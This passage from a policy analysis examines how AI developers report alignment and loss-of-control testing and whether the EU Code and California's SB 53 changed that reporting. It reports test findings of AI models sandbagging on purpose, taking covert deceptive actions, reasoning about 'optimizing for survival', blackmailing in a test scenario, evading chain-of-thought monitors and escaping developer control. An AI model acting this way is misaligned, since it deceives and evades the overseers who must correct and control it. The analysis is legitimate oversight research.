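Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 is an exception to this pattern because its long alignment assessment went beyond the tests that the company's policy required. Alibaba Cloud is a smaller exception. The Index praises it for disclosing misalignment propensities more openly than its peers, although it had no framework and the evidence sheet has nothing on scheming for its Qwen 3.5 Max model.

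The frameworks also contained little on loss of control. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The frameworks concentrated on known risks such as weapons and cyberattacks, and most scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown ones. For loss of control, they typically described open research questions instead of safeguards. A company that tested only what its framework required would therefore have tested few propensities.

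Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments, which may differ from what companies do, and several frameworks have changed since. A deeper problem with this explanation is that each company writes its own framework, so a match between the framework and the published tests may only show that the company made both decisions together. Meta's framework, for example, is probably not why the company began to care about loss of control. A company's framework is a good predictor of what it will report, but it doesn't explain why the company chose to cover a particular risk.

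### Tests for misuse are more mature

Several developers have explained their reporting by saying that research on propensities is at an early stage. Meta left out its results on power-seeking because it thought the research was too immature to interpret. Google set no risk acceptance criteria for misalignment while it considered the area exploratory. In 2025 xAI called loss-of-control scenarios speculative and hard to specify.

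A study of public benchmarks seems to support them. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to sort 194,955 benchmark questions by a condensed version of the EU Code's list of capabilities and propensities. They first checked the model against experts' labels for 597 questions. Its agreement with the experts was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, on a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

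| What the question tests | Questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to make things up | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Misalignment with human intent | 813 |
| Offensive cyber capability | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capability | 17 |
| Power-seeking and similar behavior | 15 |
| Ability to evade human oversight | 0 |
| Ability to self-replicate or self-improve | 0 |
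| Ability to do AI research | 0 |

The three capabilities with zero questions would all matter for loss of control. Even the 813 questions on misalignment are of little help, because most come from philosophy exams and test whether a model knows ethical theories. A model could answer all of them correctly and still lie to its overseers.

But the same benchmarks barely cover misuse either. Only 48 questions, or about 0.02% of the total, are on cyber and weapons capabilities. So the counts show that common benchmarks miss most of the dangers in the Code, but not that misuse tests are more mature.

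That difference comes from specialist tests, which the study mostly left out. Prandi and colleagues chose six widely known benchmarks, including MMLU, a large set of exam questions. They found that OpenAI and Anthropic also used biology tests from SecureBio, a nonprofit research organization, but they didn't count those tests. They acknowledged that companies commission confidential tests from outside evaluators, but argued that such tests were not part of a public, standardized system of accountability.

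The specialist misuse tests have the advantage that many include scores from human experts, so readers can judge whether a model knows more than a virologist about troubleshooting virology experiments. A test of whether a model lies to its developer has no such natural comparison. But some misuse tests are becoming too easy for the latest models. According to the Future of Life Institute's evidence sheet, Opus 4.7 had a single-attempt success rate of 96% on the Cybench hacking challenges it was tested on, and Anthropic acknowledged that the latest models had nearly exhausted what tests of this kind can measure. The Institute also found that none of the nine companies had run controlled trials of how much its flagship model helps people cause harm.

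A mature test can still be poorly reported. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examined OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google's on Gemini 2.5 Pro using STREAM, a checklist for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks that McCaslin had helped write. Usually two of the three researchers scored each test independently, and the team gave the companies a chance to object.

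All three reports had gaps. For its best-reported test, each company at least partly met this many of the criteria that applied:

- OpenAI: 11 of 20
- Anthropic: 11 of 23
- Google: 5 of 19

Some of the omissions could change a reader's conclusion. OpenAI tested o3 and its older model o1 on an easier version of a virology test, in which the model picks one correct answer, and reported that both scored 59%, which suggests no progress. When SecureBio had both models find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Google models. Reed and colleagues added expert scores and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the others, although the experts had taken the harder version of the virology test. Anthropic described a private set of 33 bioweapons questions without giving an example, so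 readers could not tell whether the set tested simple recall or planning.

Every report failed the same seven of the 23 criteria. None gave an example question, fully explained how the company had drawn out the model's abilities, or named a concrete result that would have proved its conclusion wrong. Alignment assessments likewise seldom specify what result would stop a release. The immaturity of alignment research therefore cannot fully explain vague reporting, which is partly a general habit.

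Public tests for loss of control have also improved. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks covering the Code's four specified risks. They reworded the items, placed them in simulated workplaces, and tested 18 models. On loss of control, where a higher score is safer, Anthropic's models scored 75.4, OpenAI's 64.4, xAI's 60.2, Google's 52.9 and Meta's 32.5.

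These scores are hard to interpret. Across all four risks, a model's score fell by 14 to 37 points when Emmerson and colleagues counted only its worst response to each item, so the result depends heavily on how they combine responses. A human reviewer judged that 83% of sampled rewrites preserved the original harm, so about one in six may have tested something else. Still, developers can no longer say there are no public tests to run.

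More elaborate tests have problems too. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a commentary on LessWrong, calls the card particularly thorough and honest about its limits, but argues that some of its verdicts are more confident than the methods justify. One reason is that most of the evaluators are models from the same family as Opus 4.8, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

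xAI is the hardest case for this explanation. It published a sabotage audit of three Grok models in April 2026 and left the audit out of its next two cards. The test had not become less mature in three months, so xAI must have had some other reason.

### Release decisions rested on capability results

A company has less reason to publish a result that cannot change its decision to release a model. In 2025, some outside critics interpreted system cards as justifying releases with capability results and treating alignment results as optional. Anthropic's documents supported this view. Its policy had no alignment threshold for Opus 4, and the company noted that its framework did not yet depend on its first sabotage risk report.

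That description no longer fits Anthropic, which by May 2026 was assessing misalignment under the same policy as biological weapons. But a worse alignment rating did not necessarily stop a release. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5 despite rating its alignment risk higher than that of earlier Sonnet models.

Capability results also remain part of the argument about alignment. The Future of Life Institute's summary of the Opus 4.7 card gives two main reasons for the low rating: the model seemed about as well aligned as Opus 4.6, and it was less capable than Claude Mythos Preview. The second reason would still hold if the model had done somewhat worse on the alignment tests.

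OpenAI changed later. Its internal tests found GPT-5.5 "slightly more misaligned" than earlier models but found no evidence of high severity, and OpenAI released the model. It concluded that it had no evidence that GPT-5.5 had either the propensities or the long-range autonomy needed to copy itself out of the company or sabotage research there. By September 2026, OpenAI gave alignment results enough weight to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra because of them. The 2025 description still largely fits Meta, because Meta's threshold for loss of control depends on capabilities.

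Google's reporting fits this explanation very well. While Google could argue that Gemini lacked the skills to scheme, it had little need for evidence about whether the model was inclined to. When it could no longer rule out those skills in Argon, it published its first separate alignment assessment. Google had already built this reasoning into its framework. For the other companies, the link between the role a result played and whether it was published is mostly outsiders' inference.

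Whether a result affected a decision doesn't fully explain whether a company reported it. Anthropic published its long assessment of Opus 4 when it was still optional, while OpenAI has not published the names or scores of the alignment tests that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. System cards accompany releases, so the results that matter most to a decision may stay private because they prevented a release.

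xAI's history suggests a further complication. It made a dishonesty rate a formal condition for deployment, and then released models that exceeded the limit. Once a result can block a release, a company has more reason to measure it carefully, but also more to lose from publishing it.

### Candid results bring bad headlines

Evidence for this explanation is almost entirely indirect, because a company that hid a result to avoid bad press would hardly announce it. What outsiders can see is where companies put their bad news:

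- Google mentioned outside testers' finding of strategic deception in the text of its Gemini 3 Pro report, but left it out of the table of key results.
- Meta described "emerging evidence of self-directed sandbagging" in the body of its Muse Spark report and omitted it from the summary.
- OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra included the UK institute's simulated attacks, but its launch announcement did not.

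All three companies disclosed the finding but made it harder to notice. They may have worried about headlines, or they may have thought the finding was too uncertain for a summary. If companies mainly wanted to avoid bad press, they could have left these findings out altogether, so the worry seems to affect where they report a result more than whether they report it.

Anthropic is the main counterexample. The blackmail test became the best-known part of the Opus 4 card, and Anthropic responded with longer assessments in later cards. Meta also published an unflattering comparison of Muse Spark with two competitors' models in the office scenarios. Such publicity may even help a company that wants customers and recruits to see it as candid.

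Companies also face criticism for saying too little. In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi called OpenAI's card "stingy" after reading Anthropic's cards for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, he contrasted Anthropic's 150 pages with Google's brief account of its Gemini 3 Pro tests, though he complained that both companies mentioned tests without giving the results. Such criticism reaches far fewer people than a story about blackmail. It is hard to know whether specialists' complaints matter more to a company than a week of alarming coverage, especially if it sells to cautious businesses.

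### Developers differ in research staff and priorities

Anthropic had more to report because its researchers built the automated audit and many of the interpretability tools that later appeared in its cards. By contrast, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, whose Grok 4.1 card relied on two simple tests. xAI did not answer the Institute's survey for this edition, so the reviewers based their judgment on public information and could have missed a team that left little public trace.

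Google reported little about propensities until October 2026, although it has plenty of researchers in this field. Its staff wrote the stealth and situational awareness tests that Meta later used, and results on whether Gemini models tend to scheme came out separately from the model documentation. Google's model reports rested on a different argument, so the limited reporting reflected its priorities more than its expertise.

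The Index gave Meta an F and Google a D for existential safety, which covers research on extreme risks. Yet in spring 2026 Meta published far more than Google about what its model tended to do. It did so partly by bringing in Apollo Research, which had also tested GPT-5.5 for OpenAI.

Outside testers can make up for a small team if the company gives them enough access. The UK's AI Security Institute examined an unreleased version of Opus 4.7 for misaligned behavior and could read its full chain of thought. OpenAI gave outside evaluators at most two to three weeks of continuous access to GPT-5.5 before its release.

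But developers that hire outside testers do not always publish the results. xAI had outsiders test an early version of Grok 4.20 for deception and scheming, and did not publish their findings. The company may have lacked the staff to design such tests itself, but publishing the findings would not have required more researchers.

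## Whether the legal categories changed what developers published

By January 2026, developers were expected to address loss of control under both the EU Code and SB 53. Several adopted the legal wording in their safety frameworks, and some cited the law as their reason. There is much less evidence that either text led a developer to run more tests of what its models tend to do, or to publish more of the results.

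### What each developer changed, and when

The Code came out on July 10, 2025. The EU duties it explains began on August 2, 2025, and the EU gained the power to enforce those duties a year later, on August 2, 2026. SB 53 took effect between those dates, on January 1, 2026. The table lists each developer's changes alongside these dates. A developer can name loss of control in its framework, test for it or publish the results without doing all three.

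| Developer | Named loss of control in a framework | Added tests | Published more results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | December 2025 | By May 2025 | May 2025 (30 pages on alignment); 49 pages by September 2026 |
| OpenAI | May 2026 | Deception tests by May 2025 | August 2025 (GPT-5); more in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Google DeepMind | February 2025, as "deceptive alignment"; broader from September 2025 | Stealth tests by mid-2025; a wider alignment assessment by October 2026 | November 2025 (stealth scores); October 2026 (alignment assessment) |
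| xAI | August 2025 | August 2025; a sabotage audit in April 2026 | August 2025; April 2026; less from July 2026 |
| Meta | Spring 2026 | By April 2026 | April 2026 |

Developers changed their frameworks fairly close to the dates when legal requirements took effect or became enforceable. Anthropic published its new framework 13 days before SB 53 took effect, and xAI revised its own two days before. OpenAI's change came about nine weeks before EU enforcement began, and another xAI revision took effect about a month before.

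The timing of the tests matches the legal dates less closely. Anthropic and OpenAI were testing for deception before the Code came out. Meta published its longest account of its tests with Muse Spark in April 2026, and Google published its longest with Gemini 4 Argon in October.

The Code could have influenced tests run before July 2025, because drafts were already circulating. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies that want to comply, mentions an earlier edition based on the Code's third draft. But no public evidence shows that the drafts prompted Anthropic's first alignment assessment, which the company called a pilot.

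### Frameworks that developers wrote for the law

Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework is the clearest example of the law affecting what a developer published. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported on December 19 that Anthropic was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with SB 53. In its announcement, Anthropic linked the framework to the law's requirement to publish one. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons (including biological ones), and "the risks of AI sabotage and loss of control".

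Anthropic's main policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had no such category at the time. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists that policy's subjects as weapons, cyber operations and automated AI research. A later Anthropic page, *Voluntary Commitments*, adds harmful manipulation to the subjects of the compliance framework. That category is in the Code but not in SB 53, so Anthropic probably had the EU duties in mind as well.

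Anthropic said that much of its compliance framework "reflects an evolution of practices we've followed for years". Its first long alignment assessment, published seven months before the framework, supports this. SB 53 did change the legal status of the work. Before 2026, Anthropic could have stopped assessing sabotage without any penalty under the law. California can now fine it if it promises an assessment in its compliance framework and skips it.

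On May 28, 2026, OpenAI similarly announced a document explaining how its practices "align with emerging legal requirements", and named both SB 53 and the Code (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Its definition of loss of control combines the EU's wording about directing, modifying or shutting down a model with California's wording about evading a developer's controls.

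The Code lists more possible causes than OpenAI does. METR copied most of the Code's list into its template, including power-seeking and resistance to having one's goals changed. OpenAI omits both but keeps deception and misalignment with human intent. It also lists self-improvement twice, which suggests that the legal text was condensed hastily.

OpenAI then defines three tiers for loss of control:

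- **Tier 1.** The model can complete complex tasks but falls short of expert humans. It deceives people only in narrow scenarios with heavy prompting.
- **Tier 2.** The model roughly matches an expert on long tasks. It can reliably evade detection across several kinds of test, including monitoring of its chain of thought.
- **Tier 3.** The model outperforms leading experts and works alone for long periods. It can hide its behavior so well that monitoring cannot rule out an escape from human control.

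These tiers mostly describe what a model can do, so OpenAI could place a model in Tier 2 without knowing whether it ever evades a monitor unprompted. OpenAI calls the tiers "exploratory", except for the parts about AI self-improvement. It sets no tiers for harmful manipulation. The Code requires measurable tiers for both risks. OpenAI describes the document as a public summary, so the full version that the AI Office receives may be more precise.

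GPT-6 Astra came out about three months later, and whether it belongs in Tier 2 is largely a matter of judgment because the tier has no pass rate. Monitors that read only its chain of thought missed most of its deliberate mistakes on a sandbagging test, which suggests that it does. Monitors that could also see its actions caught every attack on a planted target, which suggests that it doesn't.

### Legal promises and voluntary ones

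Anthropic and OpenAI now each have two frameworks, one for legal compliance and one that they describe as going further. This split may affect public reporting more than the new legal categories do. SB 53 penalizes a large developer for breaking the framework it publishes under that law. If the penalty applies only to the compliance framework, a developer can drop a promise in its other framework without a fine, as long as it does not mislead anyone about it.

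Some of the most informative documents about misalignment are voluntary. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective February 24, sets rules for risk reports and outside reviews of them. Anthropic describes the policy as a voluntary framework, so its August 2026 risk report, which raised the estimated risk from misalignment, probably went beyond what California required. A regulator could argue that the two frameworks belong together, but neither company has presented them that way for legal purposes.

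Anthropic had argued that SB 53 would stop companies from quietly abandoning their transparency commitments, but xAI's record suggests that this protection is limited. When xAI adopted the EU's definition of loss of control in its public framework in June 2026, it also dropped its 50% limit on dishonesty in the MASK test. This made the framework less useful to someone checking a model card.

SB 53 may even have encouraged that change. Until 2026, xAI could release a model that exceeded its own limit, as it did with Grok Code Fast 1, and face only criticism. From January, doing so could have brought a fine. xAI has not given this as its reason. It had also changed how it scored the test, so the old limit no longer had a clear meaning.

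### Whether the Code influenced xAI and Google in 2025

xAI published its first full framework 18 days after the EU duties began, with loss of control as one of its two main risks. It had signed only the safety chapter of the Code, and TechInformed reports that it accused the rest of "overreach". The Code is a plausible reason for the timing. But xAI chose an existing public benchmark as its main test, and the Code does not call for an honesty score or a 50% limit.

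The evidence that the legal categories changed what Google published is weaker. Google's September 2025 revision moved closer to the Code's wording, but it broadened a category that had existed since February, and Google had been developing stealth tests before July.

Google's later changes do not fit a simple legal explanation. In April 2026, after SB 53 took effect, Google moved stealth and situational awareness into a less serious class of risk. If the legal categories had led Google to give loss of control more prominence as a separate risk, the opposite change would have been expected.

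Other companies' frameworks show little sign of a common shift by the end of 2025. Of the twelve that METR compared that December, only three, from Google DeepMind, xAI and the South Korean company Naver, listed misalignment or loss of control as a threat. A few others covered related abilities, such as autonomous replication. Two of the seven companies that had signed at least the safety chapter of the Code listed the risk, as did one of the five that had not signed.

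Those numbers are too small to show that signing made no difference. Some of the frameworks were also too old to show an effect, because they were written before the Code was final. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) dates OpenAI's version to April 2025 and Anthropic's to May 2025. And a company could change what it told the AI Office without revising its public framework.

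### Reporting on tests since the law took effect

Anthropic has published the longest series of comparable documents. Between May 2025 and September 2026, its alignment assessment grew at about the same rate as the rest of the system card, so its share of the pages barely changed. If the law had pushed Anthropic to report more on loss of control relative to other risks, that share would probably have risen. But Anthropic already gave the subject a lot of space, so it had less room to change than the other developers.

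The Code could also have changed how long outside testers get with a model. It recommends at least twenty business days of access before release, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for AI company staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026). Apollo Research had a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra for three days, and METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 over ten business days. Both models came out after EU enforcement began.

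The twenty days are a recommendation, and other evaluators may have had longer, so neither figure proves a breach. But short access was one of Apollo's reasons for declining to draw conclusions about Astra's alignment. With more time, Apollo could have run more scenarios and read more transcripts, but Astra would still often have recognized the tests.

### Meta's change without a signature

Meta rejected the Code in the summer of 2025, claiming that it restricts innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path" (Kroet, 2025). Meta's framework of July 14, 2025, published four days after the Code, still did not cover loss of control, but Meta added that category less than a year later.

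Meta's example shows that a developer can make this change without signing the Code. The law may still have mattered, because a company that refuses the Code remains subject to the AI Act. Kodama and Chen quote European Commission guidelines that suggest such a company compare its measures with those in an approved code and explain any gaps. They also warn that it may receive more requests for information and for access to its models.

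A company in Meta's position could therefore save work by adopting the Code's categories. Meta's definition of loss of control is close to the Code's, which fits this explanation. But the Code does not explain why Meta went well beyond adding a category by publishing how often Muse Spark took harmful actions in the office scenarios and comparing the model unfavorably with two competitors.

In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute credited Meta and xAI with meaningful steps toward structured frameworks but criticized the frameworks' limited scope, measurability and independent oversight. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) counts Meta's loss-of-control provisions among several constructive attempts across the industry, though the index's panelists judged those attempts "entirely inadequate".

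### Mistral and the Chinese developers

Mistral AI, a French developer, and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai offer a rough comparison, because Mistral signed the Code and the other three did not. Kroet counted 26 companies among the first signatories, including Mistral. The European Commission later listed 21, plus xAI for the safety chapter. Most signatories do not build the most advanced models, so the rules on loss of control matter for only a few.

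EU law may bind all four companies if they deploy a large enough model in the EU, whether or not they signed the Code. Kodama and Chen note that the AI Office can grant a waiver. The Code's safety chapter applies to any Mistral model in the systemic-risk group, and Mistral's other models do not need the same assessment.

SB 53 is less likely to cover them, because its computing threshold is higher and most of its duties apply only to large companies. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a policy research organization, noted in October 2025 that DeepSeek's latest models fell below California's threshold. But US government tests had found them far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules) than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Starting in 2027, the California Department of Technology must report every year on whether the thresholds are still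 appropriate.

Signing the Code does not appear to have led directly to public reporting. Mistral had signed, but by June 2026 it did not stand out from the Chinese companies. None of the four had a safety framework or scheming results in the Future of Life Institute's evidence, and Alibaba, which had not signed, was the only one the Institute praised for openness about misalignment propensities.

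This is fairly good evidence that signing the Code is not enough to make a developer publish propensity results. It is weaker evidence about the Code as a whole, because Mistral is one company, the Institute stopped collecting evidence two months before enforcement began, and Mistral may have given the AI Office material that it never published. A fairer test would be whether Mistral publishes more evidence with its next major model, now that the Office can impose fines.

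Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also have much larger safety teams than most companies, and they had published frameworks before either legal text applied. These factors probably explain more of the difference between their reporting and Mistral's than the law does.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 faced an early test in February 2026. On February 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not implemented the safeguards against misalignment that its own Preparedness Framework required. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) explains that SB 53 had made such commitments legally binding. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied.

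The dispute depends on how to read two entries in the framework. One lists safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use as a response to High cyber capability. The other calls for a safeguards report when a model has both a High rating and long-range autonomy, meaning it can carry out long sequences of actions without human direction.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) calls the wording of the company's framework "ambiguous" and says OpenAI meant to require the safeguards only for models with both the cyber and autonomy abilities. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The framework's entry on autonomy gives OpenAI's reading some support, but that reading makes the requirement in the cyber entry largely redundant. The Midas Project argued that even if the wording was ambiguous, OpenAI should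 have clarified the rule before the release.

OpenAI also had to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It relied on stand-in tests and expert judgment, and admitted in the card that it had no robust test or threshold for this ability. The card contains evidence on both sides:

- The model completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with 8 for its predecessor. OpenAI wrote that its progress suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".
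- A US government institute found that the model kept making useful discoveries after tens of hours of security analysis.
- The model solved none of the challenges in an outside company's test of planning and carrying out attacks in several stages.

This evidence shows that the exemption depended on an ability OpenAI could not measure well, though it does not clearly show that OpenAI was wrong about the model's autonomy. A cautious developer could have assumed that the model had this ability, which is the approach OpenAI took with the High cyber rating.

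OpenAI had been monitoring its internal use of Codex for about five months, but it reviewed the model's actions only after they happened. OpenAI acknowledged that this monitoring would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal use. If the stricter reading of the framework is correct, OpenAI would struggle to argue that it met the requirement.

The card also reports what the model tended to do. Apollo Research found low but non-zero rates of covert action, in which the model misrepresented or concealed something important. It also found that the model sometimes deliberately did badly on questions about subjects such as biology, even when its instructions gave no goal that would explain this. In some cases, the model reasoned about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding limits on its deployment. The card gives no rates for either behavior.

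OpenAI wrote that it did not yet have evidence that the model was inclined to copy itself outside the company or sabotage research. Apollo's sandbagging result is consistent with this, since underperforming on a quiz is a different act, but it is a reason for caution because the model was apparently trying to affect decisions about its own release. Apollo also gave the model a mean score of 0.88 out of 1 for its ability to sabotage AI research when told to, up from 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex, and warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments based on what a model cannot do.

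The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation, and the dispute does not appear to have been resolved publicly. Even without a ruling, the case shows one way SB 53 can change a debate about a system card. Before 2026, the Midas Project could have accused OpenAI only of breaking its word, but under the new law, breaking a commitment in a framework could lead to a fine.

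That gives outsiders a reason to read frameworks closely and developers a reason to word them loosely. In the framework it published in May, OpenAI promises safety measures suited to a model's capability, but the sections on risk tiers and safety mitigations don't specifically require safeguards against misalignment for models with High cyber capability. A complaint like the one in February would be harder to base on this document, though the older framework remains in use and the sequence doesn't prove that the complaint influenced the new text.

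Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because the law requires so little. A company chooses its own plan and can change it, but must follow it and describe it honestly.

### Incidents that the rules did not cover

The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites a Politico report that the Hugging Face attack fell outside SB 53's rules on disclosure and enforcement. That is plausible, because nobody was hurt, and deception by a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI disclosed its role anyway, so SB 53 had not required the most detailed public account of AI agents escaping their developer's control in 2026.

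The Code's duty to report serious cybersecurity breaches might have applied, since one of the models involved was already on the market, but any such report would be confidential.

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, although it had lobbied against the law the year before. One expert told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might be trying both to prevent a catastrophe and to hinder competitors. A company with a large safety team can meet a new reporting rule more cheaply than a smaller rival.

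Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI With New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that the state's Attorney General also intended to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". They could check whether a company's tests match its framework, which is difficult to do from a system card alone.

New York's RAISE Act, which also regulates frontier AI developers, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as quite similar to California's SB 53, except that it requires more detailed frameworks and sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports instead of 15 days. The shorter deadline will not help if an event like the Hugging Face attack still doesn't count as an incident, but the requirement for more detail could make vague frameworks harder to defend.

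### Other reasons for the same changes

Company practice may have shaped the laws, which would explain part of their apparent effect. METR traces the first frameworks to 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more joined later. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, finds that the more ambitious state bills on AI failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. Such laws should have little effect on the companies whose practices they copied and more on companies that had done less, such as xAI and Mistral. The public results for those companies are mixed at best.

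The effect of EU enforcement on the reports is even harder to judge from the dates alone. Enforcement began on August 2, 2026, less than two weeks after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack and three days after Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations. Anthropic's August risk report and the GPT-6 Astra card followed within about a month, and both companies attributed important changes that summer to incidents.

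The best explanation for Google's change is that its models became more capable. Once Google could no longer rule out that Gemini had the skills to scheme, its own rules would probably have required an alignment assessment even without the EU's. The Code may still have affected the length or structure of the Argon report, whose title, *Safety & Security Report*, resembles the name of the Code's chapter.

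Competition could lead a developer to publish more, to match a rival's system card, or less, to avoid bad press that the rival escapes. A legal duty that applied equally to all developers would reduce the incentive to publish less, but the present rules let each company decide how much to tell the public about its models' propensities.

### Changes that outsiders cannot see

The law's largest effect may be on documents the public never receives. Suppose a developer ran ten alignment tests for a model in 2024 and published five results. In 2026, because of the law, it runs 40 and gives all the results to the AI Office, but it again publishes five. Its system cards would not show the increase in testing or in reporting to the regulator.

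There are reasons to expect some effect of this kind. Under the Code, a Model Report needs far more evidence than a public summary. California requires large developers to send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, by default every three months, so a developer on that schedule would have had to submit about three by October 2026. Developers also keep fuller versions of what they publish. For example, OpenAI describes the account of cyber safeguards in the GPT-5.3-Codex card as a public summary of an internal report, though it wrote that report under its own framework.

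Confidential reporting does not guarantee better evidence, because a developer can send a regulator the same five results it gives the public. Outsiders can't tell whether the regulator got more than the public did unless the AI Office publishes at least the number and kinds of tests it receives.

California is due to release some information sooner, in anonymized summaries of critical safety incidents that will begin by January 1, 2027, according to the National Law Review. The summaries may show whether any developer has reported that a model deceived it outside a test. They are not due to cover alignment tests or the confidential assessments of internal use, so they will not show whether developers are testing more than they did before the law.
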